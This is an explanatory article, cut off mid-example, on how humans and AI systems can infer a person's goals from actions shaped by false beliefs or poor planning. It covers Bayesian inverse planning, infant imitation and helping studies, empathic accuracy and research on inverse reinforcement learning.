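# Using empathy-based AI to infer intentions that behaviour does not reveal

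## Intentions, behaviour and empathy

Intention inference is the task of working out what a person is trying to achieve from what the person does. People do it routinely, mostly without noticing. For example, anyone who sees a neighbour pushing at a door marked "pull" assumes that the neighbour wants to get in. Psychologists study this skill in infants and adults. Computer scientists try to build it into machines, because an assistant that took every action at face value would help people carry out their mistakes. Intentions are hard to infer when behaviour is misleading because a person has a false belief about the situation, or lacks the time, memory or foresight to find an action that serves the goal. One old proposal is that an observer can still recover the goal by asking what would lead a mind like the observer's own to act that way.

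Discussions of this subject quickly go wrong unless they distinguish between behaviour, intent, belief and what a person values overall. Behaviour is what a person observably does. Intent, or the intended goal, is what the person is trying to achieve by an action, whether or not the action succeeds. A belief is what the person takes to be true about the situation or about what an action will do, and a false belief is a misconception. What a person values overall is what they would put first after weighing everything they care about.

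Suppose a man whose doctor has told him to give up sugar is in a colleague's kitchen and stirs a spoonful of salt into his coffee, believing that the jar holds sugar. His behaviour is to salt the coffee, but his intent is to sweeten it. He also cares more about his health than about sweet coffee, as he would admit if asked. An observer who infers his goal from his behaviour alone wrongly concludes that he likes salty coffee, while one who recovers his intent knows that he wanted sugar. Even a correct reading of his intent does not settle how best to help him, because whether to pass him the sugar depends on his values overall. Deliberate concealment, in which a person acts to mislead observers, is a different problem.

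### From an action back to a goal

Planning starts from a goal and ends in an action. Inverse planning goes the other way: the observer lists the goals that the person might have, asks how likely the action would be under each of them, and takes into account how common each goal is to begin with. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, place the idea within the Bayesian theory of mind, a family of models that treat the understanding of other people as probabilistic inference, and trace it to work by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum in 2009. In its simplest form it is Bayes' rule:

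P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability that the observer gives to a goal before seeing anything. P(action | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that goal would act in that way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every candidate goal, then divides each product by their total so that the results add up to one. Each result, P(goal | action), is the probability of that goal given the action.

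The likelihood needs a model of how people choose. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action, and a single slip would then rule out the true goal for good. Modellers therefore usually assume noisy rationality, by way of the Boltzmann rule, which Alanqary and colleagues write as follows:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(α [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′)])

Here, s is the current state of the world, a is an action the agent can take, and s′ is the state that the action leads to. π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step, which measures how much the agent likes or dislikes it, and V(s′) is the reward the agent can expect from s′ onwards. Together they give the action's total worth. The exponential function, exp, turns differences in worth into ratios of probability. The number α sets how reliably the agent chooses the best action. At α =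 0 all actions are equally likely, and as α grows the agent comes closer to always choosing the best one.

Suppose that each step reduces the agent's utility by one unit, and that one turning at a junction makes the route to the goal two steps longer than the other. With α = 1 the agent takes the better turning about 7.4 times as often as the other (e² ≈ 7.4), and with α = 2 about 55 times as often. The rule therefore allows for random errors and makes them rarer the more utility they lose, but it does not account for an agent that plans badly in a systematic way.

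For example, an observer watches a person in a kitchen who wants either tea or coffee. The tea is in the right-hand cupboard and the coffee is in the left-hand one, and the person knows this. Before the person acts, the observer thinks they want tea with probability 0.7 and coffee with probability 0.3. The person opens the cupboard they believe holds what they want with probability 0.9, and the other one with probability 0.1. The person then opens the left-hand cupboard.

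For tea, the product is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and for coffee it is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The total is 0.34, so the probability that the person wants tea falls from 0.7 to 0.07 / 0.34, or about 0.21, and the probability of coffee rises to about 0.79. The figure of 0.9 also fits the Boltzmann rule. It makes the right choice nine times as likely as the wrong one, so if opening the wrong cupboard is worth one unit less than opening the right one, α is about 2.2, the natural logarithm of nine.

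The answer depends heavily on the model of the person. If the person is more absent-minded and opens the intended cupboard with probability only 0.6, the products become 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for tea and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for coffee. Tea is now the better guess, with a probability of about 0.61, although the prior and the action are the same as before. The assumption that the person knows which cupboard is which matters as much, since someone who had the two mixed up would open the left one to get tea. The answer therefore depends on where the observer gets P(action | goal).

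### What empathy means here

Empathy is one source of information about intentions that behaviour does not reveal. Here it means inferring another's beliefs, limits and goals by using one's own mind, or a model of a similar mind, as the guide. The discussion site LessWrong defines "empathic inference" in nearly the same way, with a person's own brain as the reference. According to its entry, the method's great advantage is that it takes far less work than modelling the other brain as a physical system and calculating what it will do. The drawback is that it does not reveal the mechanism. Someone can tell that a friend is about to go back for an umbrella without knowing how a brain arrives at that decision.

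In ordinary speech and in much of the research, "empathy" has a broader meaning. Schaich Borg and Read (2024) reviewed competing definitions in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* and found that most separate understanding another's experience, preferences or knowledge (cognitive empathy) from feelings that the other's experience sets off (affective empathy). Often they also separate both from concern for the other's welfare, which many writers call compassion or sympathy. Empathy in the narrow sense used here is a form of cognitive empathy. Some evidence supports the distinction between cognitive and affective empathy. Some people have difficulty working out what another person knows or believes but respond normally to that person's emotions, while others show the opposite pattern, and brain imaging shows different networks at work in the two abilities.

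Emotion recognition is another separate skill. A common laboratory test shows people photographs of faces and asks which emotion each face expresses. As Schaich Borg and Read point out, people can pass it by knowing what the person in the picture feels, without knowing what that person thinks, knows or believes. The man who has just tasted his salted coffee will look disgusted, but someone who correctly labels his expression can't tell from it whether he had wanted sugar, cinnamon or someone else's cup.

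Reading intent also does not require a shared feeling. In emotional contagion, people automatically take on the expressions and moods of those around them, and can do so without tracking whose mood it is. Reading intent depends on tracking which mental states belong to whom. The observer in the kitchen knows that the jar holds salt, but has to recognise that the man believes it holds sugar.

Understanding and concern can each occur without the other. A confidence trickster has to know what the victim wants and believes, and uses that knowledge against the victim. Schaich Borg and Read describe someone who mistakenly thinks another person is sad, feels for them and tries to comfort them; many theories would still count this as empathic concern. An artificial agent, like a human one, can therefore read intent accurately without caring.

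### Simulating a mind or theorising about it

Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades over two accounts of how people infer each other's intentions. Simulation theory, which the philosophers Alvin Goldman and Robert Gordon did most to develop, holds that observers pretend to have the other person's beliefs and desires, let their own decision-making work on them, and stop short of acting on the result. The result is a prediction of what the other person will do. When the goal is unknown, the observer can try one goal after another and keep whichever leads to the action the other person took. In the formula, the observer's own planner, meaning whatever turns goals into actions with all its errors and biases, supplies P(action | goal). If the observer's mind is also prone to hurry and forgetfulness, nobody needs to write down how these affect a choice.

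Theory-theory holds that we understand other people by applying learned rules about minds, such as that people look for a thing where they believe it to be, or that people who have gone without water want a drink. These rules make up a folk psychology. On this account, children build theirs much as scientists build theories, revising it when someone behaves in a way it did not predict. The likelihood then comes from these rules. An observer with the right rules can understand someone quite unlike themselves, which is hard to do by simulation, but cannot interpret behaviour that no rule covers.

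The evidence does not fully support either side. Simulation theory gained support from the discovery of mirror neurons, cells in the motor system of monkeys that fire both when a monkey reaches for something and when it sees another monkey reach. However, these cells respond to actions, and recognising an action is far from inferring the belief and desire behind it. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, report that infants can infer what another person is reaching for without any first-person experience of reaching. This counts against a strong version of simulation theory, in which the observer must replay a movement from their own repertoire. It is compatible with a weaker version, in which the observer simulates the choice of a goal rather than the movement of the arm. Studies of the adult brain suggest that the mirror system is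 more active in simple tasks, such as recognising an expression, while a separate "mentalising" network is more active in complex social judgements, and that the two can work at the same time.

Simulation comes in two forms, which can give opposite answers. An observer can imagine himself in the other person's circumstances, keeping his own character and knowledge, or he can imagine the other person there, with that person's character and knowledge. Suppose a man who is afraid of heights watches a climber stop halfway up a cliff. If he imagines himself on the rock, he concludes that the climber is stuck and wants to get down, but if he imagines someone with ten years of practice, he concludes that she is resting and intends to keep climbing. The first form is easier and works well when the two people are alike in the ways that matter to the case. The second requires information about the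 other person and relies partly on theory, because the observer has to know how ten years of climbing affects someone.

Both forms break down when the minds are too different. LessWrong's entry warns against using empathic inference on things that are not human. Its examples range from hurricanes, which people have explained as the anger of a god, to advanced AI systems, whose behaviour people try to predict by imagining themselves in the system's position. A machine that has to infer human intentions faces the same problem because it cannot assume that it works the way people do, so the definition above allows for a model of a similar mind in place of one's own. Humans resemble one another closely enough that Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, writes of a shared "empathy module".

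### How infants read failed actions

Small children can read intent, so the ability does not depend on long study. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested whether children too young to explain themselves would copy what an adult did or what the adult was trying to do. He tested forty 18-month-olds, ten to a group, with five objects made specially so that no child could have seen them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard at both ends. Another was a box with a sunken button that sounded a buzzer when pressed with a stick. The other three tasks were to hang a loop on a prong, lower a string of beads into a cylinder, and fit a plastic square with a hole in it over a post.

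One group watched the adult carry out each act. A second group watched him try and fail three times with each object, and never saw a finished act. The loop, for instance, fell to the left of the prong, then to the right, then below. He gave no sign of failure in his words or face. A third group watched him handle the objects for the same length of time without attempting the act, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

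The children who had seen only failures produced an average of 4.0 of the five acts. Those who had seen the acts succeed produced 3.8, a difference well within chance, and the two control groups produced 1.0 and 1.2. The failure group took about five seconds on average, compared with four for the children who had seen the acts succeed, so they were not finding the answer by trial and error. They could have copied the misses, since nine of the ten children who saw the adult handle the objects without purpose reproduced at least one of his arbitrary movements.

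In a second experiment, with sixty children of the same age, Meltzoff replaced the adult with a mechanical device for half of them. Its pincers gripped the dumbbell, pulled outwards and slid off the end much as human fingers do. Among the children who saw a person fail, 60% then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who saw the machine fail, though both groups had watched with equal attention. Meltzoff argued that the children understood people's acts as having goals, but may not have gone on to think of an intention in the adult's mind that caused the act.

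Huang, Heyes and Charman doubted even the more modest reading. In *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"* (2002) they suggested that a child might learn from a failed attempt only what the objects can do. A child who sees a string of beads brush the rim of a cylinder, for example, could easily infer that beads go into cylinders. They repeated the procedure in London with forty infants of about 19 months and added a condition in which a screen hid the adult's actions, so that the infants saw only how the objects looked before and after. They also scored the first thing each infant did, reasoning that a child who had understood the intention should act on it at once. The table gives the average share of target acts in the two laboratories.

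| What the child saw | Meltzoff, within 20 seconds | Huang and colleagues, within 20 seconds | Huang and colleagues, first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed act | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Failed attempts | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Start and end states only | – | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Handling without the act | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| No demonstration | 0.24 | – | – |

Infants who never saw the adult act did about as well as those who watched him fail. In their first actions, infants who saw failures did reliably worse than those who saw the completed act, and no better than the controls. In a second experiment, infants who saw only the relevant parts of the objects touch also produced as many target acts as those who watched failed attempts.

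This weakens the claim that the children were reading an intention but does not refute it. With ten infants per group, the lack of a significant difference between 0.54 and 0.48 is weak evidence that the conditions are equal, and over the full 20 seconds the failed-attempt group clearly beat the control group while the group behind the screen did not. Children can learn from an end state, but that does not prove that those who saw no end state learned in the same way. The mechanical device is also a problem for the sceptics, because it gave much the same hint about the dumbbell as the human hand did and few children acted on it, though this comparison covers only one of the five objects.

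Helping gives a cleaner test because the child has to do something for another person, not just with an object. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 infants aged 18 months in ten situations where an adult had trouble reaching a goal. Each situation had a matching control in which much the same thing happened but was not a problem for the adult. For example, the adult accidentally dropped a marker and reached for it in vain, while in the control he threw it down on purpose. Each infant saw five of the situations as problems and the other five as controls, so each comparison was between two groups of twelve infants.

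In six of the ten tasks, the infants did the helpful thing more often when the adult had a problem than when he did not, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average, and 84% of the helpful acts came in the first ten seconds, before the adult had looked at the child or mentioned his difficulty. The marker ends up on the floor in both versions, so the actions the object allows cannot easily explain why the infants handed it back in one and left it in the other. Another successful task is even more like the salted coffee example. A spoon fell through a hole into a box, and the adult, unaware of a flap in the side, tried to grasp it through the hole. Infants opened the flap and got the spoon out, which served his goal without copying his behaviour.

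In similar tasks, three young human-raised chimpanzees all reliably fetched things that a familiar carer was reaching for, but none reliably helped with physical obstacles, wrong results or wrong means. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes a goal easier to understand. Their method cannot fully separate understanding from willingness, because helping requires both. An animal or a child that does not help may have understood the situation but not wanted to help.

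All these groups were small, and findings from small groups of infants do not always replicate. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a coordinated replication across many laboratories, tested the well-known claim that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who gets in its way. Only 49.34% of the infants chose the helper, no different from chance. That study tested which character infants like, not whether they can read goals, so it does not bear directly on the results above. The failed-attempt finding has also been replicated. Bellagamba and Tomasello obtained it again in 1999 with 18-month-olds, though 12-month-olds seldom succeeded, and the London infants who saw failures outdid the controls over the full 20 seconds. The behaviour seems reliable, but it is less certain that the children have a concept of intention behind it.

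### How accurately adults read one another

Adults plainly have the concept, so the question is how often they are right. William Ickes and William Tooke introduced the term "empathic accuracy" in 1988 for the degree to which one person correctly infers another's thoughts and feelings. In the method Ickes and his colleagues developed, researchers film a conversation. One of the speakers then watches the tape and notes each moment when they remember having had a particular thought or feeling, and what it was. Another person watches the same tape, which stops at each of those moments, and writes down a guess about what the speaker was thinking or feeling. The researchers score how closely the guesses match the speaker's notes.

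Accuracy on this measure varies with the relationship between the two people. Men, for example, read their friends better than they read strangers. Partners in a stable relationship tend to read each other well, but less so when the truth might hurt, such as when one judges whether the other finds a third person attractive. Accuracy also depends on effort, so a low score can reflect poor motivation as much as poor ability. In one study of couples, women read their partners' emotions better than men did, but the gap became much smaller once the researchers offered money for each correct answer.

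Some of the errors are biased in one direction. Ickes and other researchers found that men who were more prone to aggression towards their wives were also less accurate at inferring the thoughts of women they had never met, and tended to interpret those thoughts as critical or rejecting when they were not. Observers who use their own minds as a guide to someone else's also bring their own expectations, and watching the person for longer will not correct a mistake if they interpret every new action according to the same expectations.

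These tests have limits as evidence about intent. They score the perceiver's guesses against the speaker's own notes, and a speaker may misremember. The perceiver also has to guess what someone was thinking during a conversation, which could be almost anything. Working out what a man wanted when he put salt in his coffee is a narrower task, because there are only a few likely goals and the jar and the cup are in plain view. A person could therefore do badly on the tests and still infer what he wanted.

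## When people act on false beliefs

A misconception is a false belief that changes what a person does. With a true belief and the same goal, the person would have acted differently. The man who salted his coffee may also be wrong about who made the jar, but that error does not affect what he does, so an observer can ignore it. Similarly, *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI assistants, counts a mismatch between belief and reality only where the false assumption matters to the task.

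Holding a false belief differs from lacking knowledge, and Alanqary and colleagues list the two separately, alongside failing to plan ahead and acting unintentionally. Someone who doesn't know where the tea is will probably look around or ask, but someone who is wrong about where it is goes straight to the wrong cupboard and looks to an observer just like someone who knows.

### Wrong about the situation, the action or the outcome

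People can be wrong about their situation, what an action will do, or whether the result will give them what they want. In each case, an action that makes sense given their beliefs can lead an observer to infer the wrong goal.

Ruan and colleagues give an example of a request based on a mistake about the facts. A programmer runs a program, gets an error message that a package (a bundle of ready-made code) cannot be found, and asks an AI assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, a separate setup that has no access to it. The programmer wants the program to run, though the request alone suggests they want a fresh copy of the package. Reinstalling it would not fix the error. Requests like this seem to be common. In an exploratory study of real exchanges between people and coding agents, Ruan and colleagues judged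 about 47% of the instructions incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task, and found that the agents recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. Many of these instructions may have been merely incomplete, so the share based on a false belief may be smaller than 47%.

A person's mistake about what an action does can mislead an observer in the same way. A woman comes home to a cold house and turns the thermostat to 30 degrees because she thinks a higher setting warms the rooms faster. With an ordinary thermostat, it only makes the heating run longer. She wants 20 degrees soon, but an observer who assumes she understands the device concludes she likes a very hot house.

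*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives a chess example of a mistake about whether an outcome serves the goal. A player whose only aim is to win may often capture the opponent's queen because they expect the capture to lead to a win. Suppose that in one position it leads to defeat. The player knows where the pieces stand and that the move takes the queen, and is wrong only about whether the capture helps them win. An observer who infers from such choices that the player values capturing queens will build an assistant that captures queens even when doing so loses the game.

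These mistakes can overlap. The man with the coffee is wrong about what the jar holds, so he is also wrong about what a spoonful from it will do. The division is still useful because each error belongs in a different part of the observer's model: the state the person believes the world is in, the rule they use to predict an action's effects, or the value they attach to the result.

### Inferring the goal and the belief together

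An observer who allows for false beliefs has two unknowns, the goal and the belief, and has to infer both from the same actions. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, write the inference as follows, with the notation slightly shortened here:

P(g, b | a) ∝ Σₛ P(g) P(s₀) P(b₀ | s₀) ∏ₜ P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) P(bₜ | sₜ)

On the left, g is the goal, b is the person's whole sequence of beliefs, and a is the sequence of actions that the observer has seen. The formula gives a probability to every pairing of a goal with a history of beliefs. Its terms work like this:

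- P(g) is the prior probability of the goal, as in the simpler formula for inverse planning.
- P(s₀) is the probability that the world started in state s₀. The observer may not know this either.
- P(b₀ | s₀) is the probability that the person started with belief b₀ when the world was really in state s₀. If the observer allows b₀ to differ from s₀, the person can be wrong.
- P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) is the probability of the action at step t, given the goal and what the person believed just before acting.
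- P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) is the probability that the action turned the old state of the world into the new one.
- P(bₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the person holds belief bₜ once the world is in its new state.

The symbol ∏ₜ multiplies the last three terms together over all steps, and Σₛ adds the results over every course the world might have taken, because the observer wants to know about the person, not the world.

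The inference depends mostly on the action term. Ying and colleagues set it by the Boltzmann rule, as proportional to exp(−βQ̂), where β measures how reliably the person picks the best action and Q̂ is the estimated cost of reaching the goal after taking that action. They compute Q̂ from the state the person believes the world is in. If someone wrongly believes the tea is in a distant cupboard, walking there therefore counts as a good plan, even though the cupboard is empty.

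The tea example shows the effect in numbers. The tea is again on the right and the coffee on the left, with the same probabilities of 0.7 for wanting tea and 0.9 for opening the intended cupboard. Suppose now that someone rearranged the kitchen last week, and that the observer sees a 0.4 chance that the person still believes the contents are the other way round. The observer takes this chance to be the same whichever drink the person wants. The person opens the left-hand cupboard. There is only one action and the observer knows where everything is, so the formula comes down to four products:

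| Goal | Belief about the cupboards | Prior for the pair | Chance of opening the left | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Correct | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.09 |
| Tea | Swapped | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.9 | 0.252 | 0.54 |
| Coffee | Correct | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.162 | 0.35 |
| Coffee | Swapped | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.468. The two rows for tea add up to 0.294, so the probability of tea is 0.294 / 0.468, or about 0.63. When the observer assumed that the person knew which cupboard held what, the same action gave tea a probability of 0.21. The probability that the person has the cupboards mixed up also rises, from 0.4 to about 0.56, which suggests that someone who wants to help could tell the person where the tea is.

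A much smaller doubt would have changed the best guess, because tea becomes more likely than coffee once the chance of a mix-up passes 0.25. At exactly 0.5, the action gives no information about the goal, and the probability of tea stays at 0.7.

Ying and colleagues did not test whether people make such inferences about false beliefs. They recruited 222 people to play a treasure hunt in which a player could watch another agent for a small penalty or explore alone for a larger one. Their model's predictions of how long players would watch had a correlation of 0.83 with how long they did. The watched agent always knew where everything was, and the players knew this. Ying and colleagues list this as a limitation. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), an earlier paper, also restricts the formula. It sets every belief equal to the true state, which excludes false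 beliefs.

A later version of that work, *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024), allows false beliefs properly. It lists possible starting beliefs separately from possible starting states and combines each pair with every goal. It also makes each new belief depend on the one before, so a person can stay wrong, whereas in the formula above each belief depends only on the present state. The drawback is that the number of possible beliefs grows quickly with the number of states. The method builds each belief by dividing a fixed number of equal portions of probability among the possible states. With three portions, there are 4 possible beliefs about two states, 20 about four states and 220 about ten.

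### Learning what a person thinks the controls do

Even the version that allows false beliefs lets the person be wrong only about the state of the world, because the planner that predicts their actions still uses the correct rules for what each action does. It doesn't fit the woman with the thermostat, who knows that the house is cold and that the dial is at 18. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) addressed her kind of mistake in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, proposing that actions that look poor in the real world may be close to the best ones in the world as the person believes it works. For example, people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia, which may be why drivers skid on icy roads.

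Reddy and colleagues started from inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods that estimate a reward function from behaviour. Such methods usually describe the person with two equations:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], where s′ follows T(s′ | s, a)

The first is the Boltzmann rule again, where Q(s, a) is the total worth the person expects from action a in state s. In the second, R and V have the same meaning as before, E is the average over possible next states s′, and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. T gives the probability of each next state. Most methods use the real T and solve for R. Reddy and colleagues took R as known, at first, and solved for T, which then describes what the person expects each action to do.

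The method has three steps. First, the researchers record the person's actions on several training tasks whose goals they already know. They cannot find T from what followed each action, because the recording shows what really happened, not what the person expected.

In the second step, a computer searches for one T, shared by all the tasks, and a separate Q for each task. The aim is to make the recorded actions as probable as possible while keeping each Q consistent with the second equation. The computer does this by minimising a total penalty for improbable actions and violations of the equation.

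The third step applies the learned T to a new task with an unknown goal. To help immediately, the computer works out which next state the person expected their action to produce, and treats that state as their intent. To learn what the person wants overall, it uses the learned T in place of the real one in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

One training task is not enough to infer what a person believes the buttons do. If the person is trying to reach the top corner of a grid, a T in which every button leads straight to that corner explains any sequence of buttons. That T fails when the same person has to reach other squares, so Reddy and colleagues used many targets. They also tried limiting the inferred beliefs to results that some real action could produce, which assumes that the person knows the possible moves but has mixed up the buttons.

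They first tested the method on simulated users, whose false beliefs they could set themselves. In a seven-by-seven grid, some users had their four direction buttons scrambled, either in the same way everywhere or differently in different parts of the grid. The method recovered the scrambled beliefs more accurately as the number of training targets rose from one towards 49, and it did much better when the scrambling was the same everywhere. In a second simulation, users steered a point towards a target, believing that the arrow keys set its speed when they actually set its acceleration. These users overshot, swung back and forth around the target or left the area. From 1,000 demonstrations on each of 49 targets, the method correctly recovered the users' belief that inertia did not exist. In a third test, again with scrambled buttons, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to find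 the users' goals, but it succeeded once it was given the learned beliefs.

The user study had 12 participants, with an average age of 24. They played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as nine tasks with known goals. Each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with assistance, and the order varied between participants. To represent the players' beliefs, the researchers drew 100 random settings of the game's physics and estimated how much weight to give each. The players acted as though gravity were weaker than it was, and the learned model accordingly had a slower game speed than the real game.

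The assistance was a form of shared control, in which a person and a machine jointly operate a device. Whenever a player pressed a button, the computer used the learned model to infer where the player expected the craft to go next, then fired whichever thruster would produce the most similar result in the real game. It did not need to know where the player was trying to land. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). They also switched between actions more often, with 84 actions a minute instead of 18, and the craft moved 30% more slowly on average.

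The players also rated a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |

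The first two rows measure the gap between behaviour and intent almost directly. The rating for "my actions" did not change reliably, while the rating for "my intended actions" almost doubled, even though the computer was now replacing the players' button presses.

The study shows that the learned model is useful for helping people, but not that the players held the beliefs it describes. Reddy and colleagues could check the inferred internal models of simulated users against the truth, but nobody can do that for a person. They also point out that people may know the real physics but be unable to plan with it, and so plan with something simpler. A player who understood gravity but reacted too slowly would also play better in a slower game. The study compared the assistance only with no assistance, so it does not separate the benefit of inferring intent from the benefit of a steadier spacecraft.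 The help also did not depend on the individual's quirks. The researchers trained each participant's assistant on the play of earlier participants, then confirmed that the participant's own play led to the same model, which suggests that most people make the same mistake.

The method requires the observer to know the goals of the training tasks and how the world really works. It also requires that the person's beliefs stay the same throughout and that the person act sensibly given those beliefs. Reddy and colleagues used simple models of belief, with only a handful of adjustable numbers in the tasks with continuous motion, and expected larger models to need better safeguards against false solutions.

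### What followed

Later researchers have relaxed several of these conditions. People's beliefs about a machine change as they practise with it and learn how it behaves. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) uses recordings of people who are still learning to estimate both their starting beliefs and the rule by which those beliefs change. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) allows for an operator who has inaccurate beliefs about the robot's behaviour, and updates its model of the operator during the task. Robotics research has also addressed mistaken beliefs about the current state of the world. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) had a robot estimate what a human teammate believed about a household as the two moved through it, and used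 the estimate to offer help. They tested this mainly in simulation and extended it to a physical robot.

Marklund and Van Roy studied mistaken beliefs about what an outcome is worth. In their method, a person compares pairs of short clips, and the computer models each choice as depending on the reward collected during the clip plus the person's own estimate of what will follow from its last state. Because the method fits the two parts separately, the estimate can be wrong without distorting the inferred reward. They simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid, one of whom wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the other side. The two made different choices, and the method recovered the same goal from both, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons even for this small grid.

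All these methods model people only approximately, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that in the worst case a tiny error in the model can produce a huge error in the goal. Their proof uses a contrived person who departs from the model in exactly the actions the observer happens to see. They also proved that, under a smoothness condition that rules such people out, the expected error in the goal grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. For false beliefs about what actions do, this bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, which is closer to 1 for people who plan further ahead. The factor is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99, so the guarantee can be too loose to be much use for people who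 plan far ahead.

Their experiments were more encouraging than the formula. They recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, who again failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The more closely the assumed model matched how these people played, the more accurate the inferred goal was. However, Hong and colleagues assumed throughout that a correct model of the person would lead to only one possible goal.

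### Strange beliefs and strange goals

That assumption often fails when the observer has to infer beliefs and goals at the same time. In the table for the kitchen, someone who wants tea but has the cupboards mixed up opens the left cupboard with probability 0.9, and so does someone who wants coffee and knows where it is. The observer can't tell them apart from the action, and the only reason to prefer tea is that the observer gave the first combination of goal and belief a higher prior probability (0.28 versus 0.18).

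More behaviour of the same kind does not settle what the person intends. Suppose they repeatedly set off for the left-hand cupboard, but the phone always rings before they can open it. The observer can soon rule out a slip, but the other two explanations stay in the ratio of 28 to 18, so the probability of tea settles at about 0.61.

The same ambiguity arises with quantities. A lottery ticket's appeal depends on how likely the buyer thinks a win is, multiplied by how much they value the prize. Someone who buys one may value the prize enormously or may greatly overestimate the odds, and doubling either number has the same effect on the decision. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) estimates a person's rewards and beliefs together, and reports this problem in its own method. Without further constraints, the method explains an action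 both by raising the estimated reward and by making the person's estimated expectations more optimistic, and it cannot distinguish the two. Wei and colleagues therefore add a setting for how accurate the observer assumes the person's beliefs are. With a high setting, the method has to explain odd behaviour mostly by odd goals, while a low one leaves more room for odd beliefs. The observer has to choose the setting, and Wei and colleagues claim only that it eases the problem to some extent.

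An observer who makes the wrong assumptions about how someone behaves can confidently infer the wrong intention. *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a simulated learner that is looking for a purple key but can see only a small area around itself. While exploring, it happens to move towards a yellow key. A simulated teacher that expects efficient behaviour infers that the learner can see everything and wants the yellow key. Another teacher, with a better model of how this learner explores, avoids the mistake because it recognises that a learner who could see everything and wanted the yellow key would have taken a different path.

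Reddy and colleagues avoid the trade-off by learning a person's beliefs while the goals are known, and only then inferring new goals. They also tested a version of an earlier method that estimates both at once, and it did better than chance but much worse than their own. Their method requires a period when the person's goals are certain, which is easy to arrange when the researchers tell players where to land. In a kitchen, the observer would need to have heard the person ask for tea, or to have some other evidence of what they want or believe.

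## When people plan badly or slip

People can understand their situation correctly and still defeat their own goal. Someone going out to buy milk may pull the front door shut, knowing that it locks by itself and that the keys are on the hall table, because they didn't think ahead to coming home. Such mistakes come from limited computation, meaning too little time, memory or planning ability to find the best action for one's goal. Alanqary and colleagues cite locking oneself out and losing at chess as everyday events that a model of near-perfect planners cannot explain.

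Limited computation can mislead an observer in several ways. A person with a short planning horizon thinks only a few steps ahead and chooses whatever looks best over those steps. Most people also plan in pieces, working out the first part and carrying it out before thinking about the next. This saves effort, but one piece can get in the way of another, as when someone fills the boot of a car with small bags and has to take them all out again to fit the suitcase.

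A person can also temporarily get the goal itself wrong. In an example from Alanqary and colleagues, someone who wants to spell "pear" with lettered blocks stacks "paer". Each move fits the spelling they have in mind, so the plan is sound and only their description of the goal is wrong.

In a slip, the goal and the plan are both right, but the person carries out the plan wrongly, for example by picking up the neighbouring block. An observer has to consider slips and bad plans together, because either could explain a single odd action. How long the error lasts can help to tell them apart. Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for the keys may have slipped, as Alanqary and colleagues point out, while someone who reaches the bus stop before turning round probably planned badly.

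### Why random noise is a poor model

The Boltzmann rule describes slips fairly well, but people tend to repeat the same planning errors in similar situations.

Suppose a player in a maze has one key, which works only once. One prize is just behind a near door. Another is farther in the same direction, but a second locked door blocks the way, so a player who wants the far prize has to save the key for a door on a different path. The observer starts with a probability of 0.5 that the player wants each prize. The player then unlocks the near door.

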